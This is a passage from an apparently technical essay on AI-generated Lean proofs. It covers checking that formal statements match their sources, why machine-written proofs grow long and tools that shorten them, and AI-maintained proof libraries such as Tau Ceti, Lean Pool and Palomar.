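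### Ways to reduce the reading

Using definitions that many people have already checked helps most directly. If ten-proofs had used Mathlib's definitions wherever they existed, its readers would have had fewer private definitions to compare. The Hodge statement is long because Mathlib lacks the notions it needs, and it would shrink to a few lines if Mathlib contained them. Someone still has to check each new definition once, but later readers can rely on that work.

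Theorems about a definition can also test it. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime would have exposed Sonny's faulty definition at once. Sometimes a few theorems are enough to identify the object completely. For instance, all complete ordered fields have the same structure, so once a system has proved that its real numbers form one, nobody needs to read how it constructed them.

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents used such tests while translating a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. Before relying on a declaration, they searched for counterexamples to it and for absurd objects that satisfied it. They still missed one mistake, in which an agent left out the condition on variables at the end of a long definition of a rule of inference. Later agents repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the rule, and they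 could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

The experts on that project spent about six person-months and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At 160 working hours a month, their time averages nearly three hours for each of the book's 341 formalized items. The agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3, and current models would probably need less help.

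Another approach is to have two AI systems translate the same text separately and then prove that the results are equivalent. This works well for definitions, where the proof might show that a number satisfies one definition of "prime" exactly when it satisfies the other. For theorems it can mislead, because any two statements that have proofs are equivalent. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" imply each other simply because both are provable. A powerful prover could therefore prove that a mistranslation is equivalent to a correct translation.

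The comparison has to use methods too weak to prove both theorems from scratch. Feng and colleagues built such a checker, which compares a model's translation with a reference version by unfolding definitions and, in some cases, running one of Lean's automatic tactics. The best of 17 models passed on 20.3% of the translation tasks. A test this strict may reject some faithful but unusual translations. Even a perfect match proves little if both systems made the same mistake, and two models could easily miss the same condition at the end of a long definition.

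AI auditors can compare the formal version with the prose directly, but their record is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, after other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious problems. Meta's paper reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy looked through those statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

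Later models have done better on narrower tasks. GPT-6 Astra Ultra described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes, although the prompts told it where to look and what to suspect. The agents at Artificial Wasteland found thirteen overstatements without such precise directions. A reported mismatch is useful whoever finds it, because anyone can check it against the source. An auditor's report that everything matches is much weaker evidence, especially if the auditor is the same model that wrote the translation.

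### What two AI systems must agree on

For a formal proof to mean the same to two AI systems, they need the same statement in the kernel's language, the same definition for every name in it, down to the most basic definitions, and the same logic and axioms. Matching source text is not enough. Sonny's file contains the text `2 + 2 = 5`, where the meaning of the plus sign depends on a definition elsewhere. Lean searches for that definition automatically, and the result can change with the version of Lean or the imported files.

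Exports avoid this problem because they record what the search found. In his checks of the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland used a cryptographic hash to confirm that his export of the challenge was identical to one that another project had published. Two systems that define the same notion differently need a proof that the definitions are equivalent before they can exchange theorems about it. Systems that use different proof assistants also have to translate between different foundations, and a familiar name may have a different meaning in another assistant.

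None of this requires the systems to agree on an English reading. Two systems that shared Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would still understand each other, and either could send the other a proof that it is false. The English matters when someone asks one of them whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, or when a system looks for a theorem by its usual name. The receiver then needs to know who compared the formal statement with the informal one. Kallel and El Louadi propose that every release name that reviewer, give their qualifications, and list the definitions from outside a vetted library. A program can extract this list, but the reviewer's name is useful only if the receiver has some reason to trust them.

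## Why AI-written proofs are long, and what shortens them

Even a theorem as simple as `swap`, which turns "p and q" into "q and p", has Lean proofs of different lengths. An author who wants to display each intermediate result can write:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have hq : q := h.right
  have hp : p := h.left
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

Lean already contains this theorem as `And.symm`, so an author who knows that can replace all three commands with `h.symm`. That proof is shorter because it reuses an existing one, but a reader learns less from it.

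The length of a formal proof depends on what the library supplies, how much reasoning the author leaves to automatic tactics, how much the author chooses to show, and how often the text repeats itself. Repetition can matter most because it multiplies the length of whatever is repeated.

### What thirty lemmas can save

Suppose that a property P holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Induction proves at once that P holds for 2³⁰. Without induction, the direct proof goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, and takes over a billion steps.

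With lemmas, about thirty short entries are enough:

- Lemma 1: for every n, P(n) implies P(n + 2). The proof applies the given rule twice.
- Lemma 2: for every n, P(n) implies P(n + 4). The proof uses Lemma 1 twice.
- The pattern continues up to Lemma 30: for every n, P(n) implies P(n + 2³⁰). The proof uses Lemma 29 twice.

Setting n to 0 in Lemma 30 gives the result. Replacing each use of a lemma with its proof would double the text at every level, and after thirty levels it would again contain over a billion steps.

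The saving depends on each lemma being stated for every n. Lemma 30 uses Lemma 29 twice, first to get from n to n + 2²⁹ and then to get from there to n + 2³⁰, so a version of Lemma 29 for one particular n would cover only the first use. Storing identical pieces only once, as Lean's export files can, would not shorten the billion-step proof, because each step concerns a different number.

### What happens without any lemmas

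Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in pure logic, because a mechanical procedure called cut elimination turns any proof with lemmas into one without them. But in 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that the resulting growth in length can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

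The example above shows that such towers of lemmas come from repetition. All thirty lemmas use the same argument, which an author can state once. Call a number x "good" if, for every n, P(n) implies P(n + 2ˣ). Then 0 is good, because 2⁰ = 1 and the given rule says that P(n) implies P(n + 1). If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹.

Like P, "good" now holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, so the same trick works on "good", and then on the property that results. Each layer adds only a few lines to the proof but another exponential to the number it reaches. Six layers are enough to prove P for 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. A proof without lemmas would have to pass through every smaller number, and no computer could store it.

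Machines therefore need abstraction too, since no amount of speed or memory can make up for a gap this large. However, the theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that the proof of an ordinary result in number theory would grow this much without its lemmas.

Dividing a proof into parts can also hide simplifications, which is why Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof temporarily flattened it.

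### Replacing steps with a calculation

Computational reflection shortens a proof by replacing many similar steps with one run of a program that someone has proved correct. Take the statement that 7,919 is prime. A step-by-step proof has to show that none of the 87 numbers from 2 to 88 divides it. (The square of 89 is already too large.) With reflection, the author instead writes a function called `check` that tries all those divisors, and proves once that its answer is reliable:

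```
theorem check_correct (n : ℕ) (h : check n = true) :
    Nat.Prime n := ...

theorem prime_7919 : Nat.Prime 7919 :=
  check_correct 7919 rfl
```

The dots stand for the general proof. In the second theorem, `rfl` makes the kernel run `check` on 7,919 and confirm that it returns `true`. The proof that 104,729 is prime is just as short, but the kernel now has to try 322 divisors.

Reflection thus makes proof files shorter but increases checking time. Every checker has to repeat the calculation, and a kernel usually calculates far more slowly than compiled code. That is how a one-line command in the Riemann hypothesis proof could exhaust lean4lean's step limit. Relying on compiled code instead, as `native_decide` does, enlarges the trusted base.

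Some proofs would hardly be practical without reflection. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem used it to check hundreds of configurations of regions on a map. The whole proof takes about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to computer scientist Zoe Paraskevopoulou's essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

A human reader who understands `check` understands every proof that uses it, but a heavily optimised program may be harder to follow than the steps it replaces.

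### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enormous despite its many lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof and that it is more than five times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic's companion report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs. The proof uses an established argument from the 1990s.

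Kevin Buzzard writes in *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof on his own machine. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Even there, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The proof is five or six times as long as Mathlib, so an average line took three or four times as long to compile as one in Mathlib.

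Some of the length was unavoidable. A journal article can cite earlier work, but a formal proof must include whatever the library lacks, and Mathlib lacked most of the theory of modular curves. Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages of literature, but even if there were 10,000 pages, the proof would have 1,300 lines of Lean per page.

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the human-written project that Buzzard leads. Claude listed several kinds of waste. Generated preambles, which switch off parts of Mathlib's automation to give each proof a fixed environment, make up 31% of the bytes. About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Anthropic's announcement attributes about 7% of the lines outside the preambles to failed early attempts.

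The copying seems to result from how the agents worked. Their platform, Prove2Me, treated each theorem as a separate task and checked its proof using only the statements of the theorems it cited. This let many agents work in parallel without recompiling one another's proofs. But agents couldn't use a small lemma inside another agent's file, so they had to copy it or prove it again.

Tidying up the proof would shorten it less than these figures suggest. It has about 10.5 million lines without the preambles, and removing the copies and the remains of failed attempts would still leave at least 7 million, nearly three times the size of Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis proof likewise became short only after a rewrite.

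Many of the theorems are also narrow. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers and found that some results cover only Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce. In its assessment, Claude also describes its versions of several famous theorems as restricted. A special case may be quicker to prove, but like a lemma about one particular n, it often cannot be reused.

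The proof is also fragile, despite the preambles. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some at 2,000 times the default. Mathlib had five such settings, each for a single declaration.

### How AI provers use automation

At a smaller scale, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) compares AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems with versions cleaned up by hand. Much of the AI text was irrelevant to the result. Macbeth concluded that the models had not learned the full strength of the tactics they were using, so they wrote out steps that a tactic would have done.

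One of the problems was to find the positive solution of this equation:

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0

The two main steps of Macbeth's own solution are clearing the denominators and calling a standard algorithm for polynomial equations to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0. The proof does not need to include how the algorithm found this, because anyone can confirm by multiplying out that the left side, once the denominators are gone, equals −64(x − 13)(x + 3). The positive solution is therefore 13.

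Macbeth recommends this style, in which a proof has few steps and each step uses a well-defined algorithm, and describes it as hard for people to write but easy to read. The AI proofs rarely used it. This may be because Lean's tactic for this calculation, `polyrith`, replaces itself in the script with the answer it finds, so its name never appears in the finished proofs that models train on.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) seem to make the opposite complaint in *ProofOptimizer*, that AI provers use strong automation where a simple step would do. Both complaints can be true of a model that has learned which tactics often work but not what each one is for. Both sources point to training as the cause, because it rewarded these provers for correct proofs and gave nothing extra for short ones. In an extreme case, the AI system Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line Lean proof of the first problem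 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

Missing abstractions add to the length. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) invited Lean users to comment on Math, Inc's AI-written proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the words `structure` and `class`, which Lean authors use to package related data and assumptions, and found neither. David Renshaw ran a tool that tries to finish each proof early with a single existing theorem, and found, among other things, two duplicate lemmas. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought the lack of abstraction came from the instructions, since models write better-organised software when asked to.

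### A comparison with a hand-written proof

Few AI-written proofs have a human counterpart close enough for a fair comparison. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) offers one of the best comparisons. The compiler, CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq), translates programs written in Rocq, and each translation step should preserve the program's behavior.

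Human experts had spent several months on the proof for one step, called CPS, which gives every function an extra argument saying what to do with its result. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the proof for an alternative step, called ANF, in about 96 hours. ANF gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Claude had the older proof as a template. The line counts were:

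| Part of the proof | CPS, by people | ANF, by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new names does not matter | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The program matches its mathematical description | 763 | 864 |
| Results for whole programs | 428 | 250 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

The AI-written proof is 47% longer, and all of the difference comes from the main theorem. The next two parts, where Claude could follow the template closely, are nearly the same length in both proofs.

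This does not show that Claude needed 47% more text than a person would have, because nobody has finished an ANF proof by hand. An earlier attempt stopped at about 1,200 lines. ANF requires extra reasoning about incomplete programs, though it avoids some of the intermediate computations that complicate CPS. However, Claude's longer proof covers only programs that finish, while the human CPS proof also covers programs that run forever. Claude also tended to reprove lemmas that already existed in files it had not imported. Paraskevopoulou cautiously takes the numbers as a sign of a more verbose style.

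### Training a model to shorten proofs

A different reward might shorten proofs if the current one is part of why they are long. Gu and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite Lean proofs in fewer tokens (roughly, words and symbols). Their count ignores comments and does not penalise long names, so the model is not rewarded for deleting explanations or shortening lemma names to `a`.

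No large collection of long proofs paired with short ones existed, so the researchers made their own. They split solutions to competition problems into small theorems and had an existing prover attempt them, which produced 145,000 proofs. The model then wrote four simplifications of each proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The researchers trained the model on the valid simplifications that cut the length by at least a fifth, then repeated the process on the shortened proofs. They trained a second version by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the length removed.

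To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes many versions, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and repeats the process with that one. The average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on the harder PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench. Longer proofs were harder to shorten.

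The final results took 2,432 attempts per theorem, in six rounds of 64 and two rounds of 1,024. That much computing may be worthwhile for a lemma that other systems will read thousands of times, but hardly for one that nobody will open again.

The shortened proofs were often faster to check as well, with 28% running at least one and a half times as fast as the originals, but some were slower. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

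AI proofs grow long partly because provers normally work by repairing errors, and an error message usually prompts a model to add something. Gu and colleagues tried giving simplifications that contained errors to another prover, along with Lean's error messages. The prover repaired many of these simplifications, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

### Shorter, faster or more robust

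*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) defines proof optimisation as rewriting a correct proof to do better on any chosen criterion, of which length is only one. It gives a general-purpose language model the compiler's feedback, relevant library results and the goals that remain between steps. Its criteria include brevity and declarative structure, meaning that the script states its intermediate results. These two can conflict, as the longer, declarative version of `swap` shows. Gu and colleagues report that this approach can shorten human-written proofs but is ineffective on the very long ones that AI provers produce.

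A later system, *ImProver 2* (2026), adds measures of how well a proof divides into parts and how much it depends on other results. Both matter when a prover reuses part of a proof, and a token count doesn't measure either.

In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and how quickly it compiles, because a short tactic can start a long search. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and gives it advice from a bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies. The bank records how much compilation time each strategy usually saves and which versions of Lean it works with. A user can ask for the shortest proof, a faster one, or one for a particular version.

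The system removed over 70% of the tokens from competition proofs but only a little over 20% from proofs in research projects. It also cut compilation time by up to 60%. The shortened miniF2F proofs worked in more of Lean's later releases than the originals did, perhaps because they have fewer steps that an update could break.

### The same steps in a better order

A proof can also become easier to follow without becoming shorter. Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026), in *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, changed only the order of the steps. They compare a proof to a blackboard lecture in which the lecturer erases each result after its last use. A crowded board makes the lecture harder to follow.

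To prove r from the premises p, q, and "if p, then q implies r", Metamath writes q, p, and the third premise, in that order, then derives "q implies r" and finally r. If each statement is erased once it has been used, the number remaining after each step is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Writing q just before the last step instead changes these numbers to 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, which lowers the peak from 3 to 2 and the total from 9 to 7.

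Finding the best order for a large proof is too slow, so Lindsay and colleagues used simple rules, such as finishing the heavier branch of an argument first. They applied these rules to 47,248 proofs in Metamath's set theory library. In proofs that use some result more than once, their best combined methods reduced both the peak and the total by about a quarter on average. In the proof that there is no largest prime, the original order introduces a fact at the first step and uses it at step 48. Reordering cut the peak from 9 to 6 and the total from 224 to 137.

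One of the best methods made some proofs worse. It raised the total in about 4% of the proofs that reuse results, and in about a fifth of them it left fewer steps directly after a step they depend on. Lindsay and colleagues present memory use only as a stand-in for human effort, so the figures do not measure how much easier people find the new versions.

Proof steps can be shown in an order that suits readers and still be checked. Metamath expects each theorem's premises in a fixed, largely arbitrary sequence, but its editors can already display the steps in one order and save them in another.

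### When people and machines benefit together

Removing duplicated lemmas and pointless steps makes a proof quicker for people to read and for machines to train on and check. AI-written proofs contain so much of this waste that a single rewrite can often make them shorter, faster to check and clearer. The gains are smaller on research projects, which suggests that such improvements become harder once the obvious waste is gone.

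After that, shortening a proof script may not make it faster to check or easier to read. Replacing ten explicit steps with one powerful tactic may slow the check. The shorter script helps a reader who knows what the tactic does, but hinders one who needs the intermediate results. Stating those results makes the script longer but usually adds little checking time.

This conflict matters less if a program can convert one version into the other. Reordering all of Metamath's set theory library takes less than four seconds, so people and the checker can each have their own order. Deleting comments is just as easy, and so is unfolding a lemma if the result is not too large.

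The opposite conversions are much harder. Someone has to notice that thirty arguments are instances of one lemma, state it generally enough to cover them all, and give it a name that helps others find it. An author who can keep only one version should keep the one with the lemmas, names and intermediate statements, because a program can produce the checker's version from it.

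## Libraries written by AI systems for reuse

A proof reuses a result when it cites the result instead of proving it again. Proofs do not always reuse lemmas that already exist. For example, the agents that wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could not cite one another's small lemmas, so they copied them or proved them again. Several projects now use AI systems to build libraries whose results later proofs can cite.

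### What makes a result reusable

A reusable result is general enough to apply to cases its author did not consider. In *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard (2026) criticised a 30-line proof by the AI prover Aristotle. The proof established a fact about two polynomials of different degree using details specific to polynomials. Buzzard would have derived it from the broader fact that a function growing strictly more slowly than another can exceed it only within a bounded range. The broader fact also covers logarithms and square roots.

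Authors also have to share definitions. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r. Another author might test the remainder after division by 2:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 2 = 0
```

Both definitions describe the same numbers, but a theorem about Mathlib's `Even` does not apply to `IsEven` until someone proves that the two are equivalent. That proof is easy for even numbers, but for two definitions of an elliptic curve it could be a project in itself. Connecting five versions of one concept takes at least four such proofs.

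A new definition is of little use without basic lemmas about it, which Lean users call an API, a term borrowed from programming. For example, a definition of even numbers needs a lemma stating that the sum of two even numbers is even. Without such lemmas, every later proof has to unfold the definition and argue about remainders. A prover must also be able to find a library's results, and those results must keep compiling when Lean changes.

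Mathlib's human reviewers check all this before they accept a contribution. Jireh Loreaux estimated in the same discussion that writing readable code takes at least ten times as much as writing code that merely compiles. Loreaux put maintainable code another factor of ten away, and code that others can build on a further ten. Generality needs judgement too, because a theorem that is too abstract takes extra code to apply to ordinary cases. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, attributes Mathlib's merely linear growth to this strict review. (By its own disclaimer, AI wrote nearly all of that paper apart from one page.)

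### The sloplib debate

Buzzard opened the discussion on 4 February 2026. His project on Fermat's Last Theorem needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AI systems could add "slop", badly written proofs perhaps ten times too long, provided that Lean accepted them. AI would also maintain the library, and he asked how it would collapse if there was enough money to keep the AI running.

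Buzzard wanted to know whether the many Mathlib maintainers who disliked the idea of an AI-written library had a good argument against it. He was not proposing to build one. The attraction was speed. AI systems were already solving some of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean, but they could not attempt the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because nobody had written the definitions needed to state its problems. Buzzard guessed that Lean needed about 1,000 more definitions to state the big new theorems in every field. AI might write them in months.

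Anne Baanen expected the library to need a lot of powerful machines just to compile. Buzzard accepted this but thought AI companies might pay.

Joseph Myers thought "ten times too long" was too optimistic, because the waste would occur at several levels. Each proof might be ten times too long, there might be ten times too many lemmas, and poor structure might lead to ten slightly different copies of each larger piece. The factors multiply, so three such levels would make the library 1,000 times too long, and n levels 10ⁿ times.

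This is a worst case, because a level stops multiplying once authors state its results once and cite them. But it is not absurd, since Luke Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof is about 1/150 the length of the original, or slightly more than two of Myers's levels. Some of that reduction came from new arguments rather than from removing waste.

Definitions caused the most disagreement. Shreyas Srinivas predicted that there would be many slightly different versions of each concept, and that users would spend their time working out which ones to avoid. Bryan Wang replied that people would produce AI-written Lean code anyway, and that one shared library would be better than many that diverge. Ruben Van de Velde doubted that putting the code in one place would make AI systems agree on one definition of a group. Martin Dvořák suggested banning new public definitions, so that the library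 would contain only theorems about Mathlib's concepts. Loreaux answered that this would not get very far, and it would certainly defeat Buzzard's purpose, which was to state theorems that Mathlib cannot yet express.

Buzzard then tried a hard definition himself, that of a connected reductive group over a field, a basic object of the Langlands program. A cheap version of Claude produced a definition that left out the condition that makes the group reductive. An expert's reply to Buzzard showed that the task is difficult even for people. One common definition fails over some fields, and the better one relies on the notion of "unipotent", which has several equivalent definitions that suit different purposes. Buzzard concluded that AI was not ready. He also recalled that people had needed three attempts to define schemes, another basic notion, correctly in Lean.

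Other objections concerned the effect on AI systems. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at a time, and Matthew Ballard pointed out that giant proofs fill that space with clutter. Alex Meiburg expected bad definitions to spread, because a model that sees careless definitions in the text it is reading tends to write more of them. Srinivas worried that later models would train on the new library, which would soon outgrow Mathlib. Michal Buran replied that companies can choose what they train on. That is true, but someone still has to separate the good parts of the library from the bad.

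Wang thought the library might fail for commercial reasons, because each AI company might keep a private copy, especially once a famous open problem came within reach. Companies have since released some very large libraries openly, though outsiders don't know what the companies have kept private.

Alex Kontorovich gave the most optimistic reply. He suggested that one AI system could write rough proofs, and others could shorten them, extract general lemmas, and put everything in the right file under the right name. He also repeated an argument by the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that mathematics corrects itself, because a wrong definition eventually causes trouble and whoever encounters it fixes the definition. However, when a wrong definition delayed the agents that translated a logic textbook into Lean, a human expert had to find it.

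Terence Tao gave his Equational Theories Project as an existing example. It determined which of over 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions. The project proved about 600,000 of the answers in Lean, and the rest follow because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Computers found nearly all the proofs, and few of the proofs give any insight. The project shows that a large collection of unilluminating proofs can be useful. It does not test the main worry, because all its statements use the same few simple definitions.

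### Merely true

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had planned a similar library, merely-true, late in 2025 but had not launched it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces its rules. Contributors must have an identifiable owner, such as a person or a laboratory. Nobody reviews their work, and software merges it if it compiles without `sorry` or new axioms. Anyone may rewrite or delete anything in the library.

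Whenever Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the maintainers delete every file that no longer compiles. Agents may then repair the deleted files and put them back. Floris van Doorn called this the project's most ingenious rule, because only robust proofs would remain and developers could test repair tools on the deleted files. The rule would also make the library a poor foundation, because if a deleted file contains a lemma that fifty other files cite, those files stop compiling too.

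The blog post favors keeping the statements and replacing broken proofs with `sorry`. It also suggests settling arguments about rewrites with a numerical score and accepting only changes that improve it. One part of the score is the sum of the squares of the proofs' lengths. A proof of 100 words would count as 10,000, while ten proofs of 10 words would count as 1,000 in total. The score therefore rewards splitting long proofs, but it does not measure whether anyone could reuse the pieces.

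### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti began within months of the debate and addresses many of the objections raised in it. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. According to Tau Ceti's documentation, people decide what to formalize and AI systems write all the Lean code.

The human part is a set of roadmaps, written mostly in ordinary text with a little Lean, that each lay out how to formalize an area of mathematics. Human reviewers approve changes to them. One roadmap covers reductive algebraic groups, the subject Claude had tried without success in February. The roadmaps focus on established material that graduate students in a field would know and leave recent research to others.

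Anyone can run a program called a worker, which has an AI agent pick a task, complete it and stop. Workers prioritize maintenance and review over new mathematics, and the project discourages people from switching those duties off. A register shows who is working on what, so two agents do not formalize the same thing. Each proposed change may add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file may have at most 1,250.

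Once a proposal compiles and passes automatic style checks, AI reviewers examine it using rubrics. Each rubric is a set of written instructions for judging one aspect of the proposal, such as correctness, generality, naming, API design or the reuse of existing results. The rubrics list faults to look for, including theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which means moving a difficulty somewhere else without resolving it. The reviewer can approve the proposal, request changes or block it. People write the rubrics but do not review the mathematics in each proposal.

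Tau Ceti always adopts Mathlib's design decisions. If Mathlib already defines a notion, Tau Ceti uses that definition, and when Mathlib adds something that overlaps with Tau Ceti, agents can switch to Mathlib's version. This is a compromise between Dvořák's ban and Srinivas's jungle, because Mathlib's definitions take precedence but AI systems still write the new ones.

The library had 1.46 million lines on 21 September, by Ilin's count, and over 3 million by 15 October, according to de Moura. It therefore more than doubled in under four weeks and grew larger than Mathlib, which took years to reach 2.5 million lines.

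So far, the time needed to compile Tau Ceti looks manageable. On the same computer, Ilin measured 7.1 hours of processor time for Tau Ceti and 9.4 for Mathlib, which was larger. Tau Ceti took about a fifth longer per line than Mathlib, while Anthropic's Fermat proof took three or four times as long per line as Mathlib. Tau Ceti also needed more memory than Mathlib, with a peak of 10.7 GB against 7.4 GB.

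### Does anyone reuse it?

Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library. One is the project's own roadmap, and two are versions of the same algebra package. The others include Lean Pool, a formalization of functions of several complex variables, and Epsilon Eridani, a similar AI-written library that also builds on a physics library. The list doesn't show how many of Tau Ceti's theorems these packages cite. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is a more substantial case, since its final statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti.

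*Lean Census* (2026) measured how much of each library's source text belongs to theorems and definitions used exactly once. The share is 31% in Mathlib, 42% in Tau Ceti, and at least half in two other AI-written libraries, Atlas and CSLib Frontier. In those last two, most of the single-use items lead to further items, forming chains of lemmas that each serve one purpose. Such chains divide a proof into steps without creating parts that another proof could share.

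Tau Ceti does better than that, but 14% of its items are private, meaning that other files are not meant to cite them, compared with 1.1% in Mathlib. An agent that needs a private lemma in another file may well prove it again. Low use inside a library is not always a fault, though. Mathlib has the largest share of items that nothing else in it uses, because it states many results for outside users.

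There is less evidence on how good the AI reviews are. Tau Ceti has prototypes in which human and AI judges choose the better of two reviews, and it maintains a public archive of evaluation data.

Lean Pool also used AI reviewers, and according to its published figures, they approved most of the submissions in nearly 300 stored reports. Among 69 pairs of reports on the same submission, only 37 reached the same verdict. The submission or the reviewing model could have changed between the two reports, and no pair is known to concern exactly the same version. Nobody independently checked which verdicts were right.

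Thorough reviews can also be expensive. The older reports had a median estimated price of $0.20, while six newer ones, from a system that reads large submissions in parts, had a median of about $89. Lean Pool had switched the service off by the time of Ilin's paper.

### An archive and a registry

Lean Pool collects finished projects instead of building one connected library. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created it, and it accepts work by people as well as by AI. Of the 211 projects it held in September, AI systems had written 102, people 70, and the two together 39. The count on its *lean-pool* page is now 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. Each project must be complete, use only Lean's three standard axioms, have a permissive licence and include a card that describes its main results in ordinary language.

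Most of the projects are independent, so two of them may define the same thing differently. But they share one version of Lean and Mathlib, which makes it possible to import results from several at once. Ilin records a few cases of this, including a proof of the Kurosh subgroup theorem that applies an earlier project's result about finite graphs.

He also cites an audit of solutions to LeanEval, a test of research-level formalization, in which Lean Pool was the most reused outside repository. The audit counted copied code but not ordinary imports. It shows that AI systems find the material useful, but a library is meant to let them import it instead of copying it.

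Palomar is a registry that does not try to maintain proofs. Terence Tao announced it in August 2026 in *Palomar*, a post on his blog, What's new. He wrote that AI systems were producing many proofs in Lean, and that people who do not know Lean found it hard to tell whether a project proved what it claimed. The Lean FRO and ICARM, an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, incubated the registry. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Kim Morrison launched it.

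An author submits a fixed version of a project to Palomar, which runs Lean and the independent checker nanoda on it. An automated review compares the formal statement with the informal one and considers whether the result would interest researchers. The registered version does not change, and any update has to go through the process again. Palomar therefore keeps a lasting record of what a project proved, but a user who wants to build on an old entry may first have to adapt it to current Lean.

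The projects differ most in what they accept and in what happens when Lean changes:

| Project | Who writes the code | What it accepts | After a Lean update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people, who may use AI but must understand the result | what human reviewers approve | people repair it |
| Tau Ceti | AI systems, following human roadmaps | what AI reviewers approve | AI systems repair it |
| merely-true (planned) | mainly AI systems | anything complete that compiles | maintainers delete what fails |
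| Lean Pool | people and AI systems | complete proofs of known results | AI systems repair it |
| Palomar | people and AI systems | versions that pass its checks | the registered version stays the same |

### When Lean changes

Lean releases a new version about once a month, and Mathlib changes daily. Proofs break when a tactic's behavior changes or when someone renames or restates a theorem they cite. Ilin lists six updates of Lean Pool. In four of them, between half and three quarters of the projects stopped compiling. The other two broke 19 of 145 projects and 3 of 148.

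The update to Lean 4.34.0 broke 97 of 191 projects, but the finished repair changed only about 6,000 of the library's roughly 3 million lines. Lean Pool assigned one AI job to each broken project, and 95 of the 97 jobs succeeded. Further work, also with AI help, fixed the remaining problems.

A repair can change a theorem, however. That update strengthened the assumptions of some supporting results, so they now apply in fewer cases. The build checks that everything in the archive still fits together, but it doesn't check whether a theorem has become weaker. A later proof outside the archive might need the old version. Anyone who relies on an AI-maintained library should therefore compare the statements they cite before and after each update, which a program can do.

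A theorem's axiom listing can also change when nobody has edited the theorem. Artificial Wasteland found this in its own Lean files and gives a short example, shown here with different names:

```
theorem even_of_test (n : Nat) (test : (n % 2 == 0) = true) :
    n % 2 = 0 := beq_iff_eq.mp test
```

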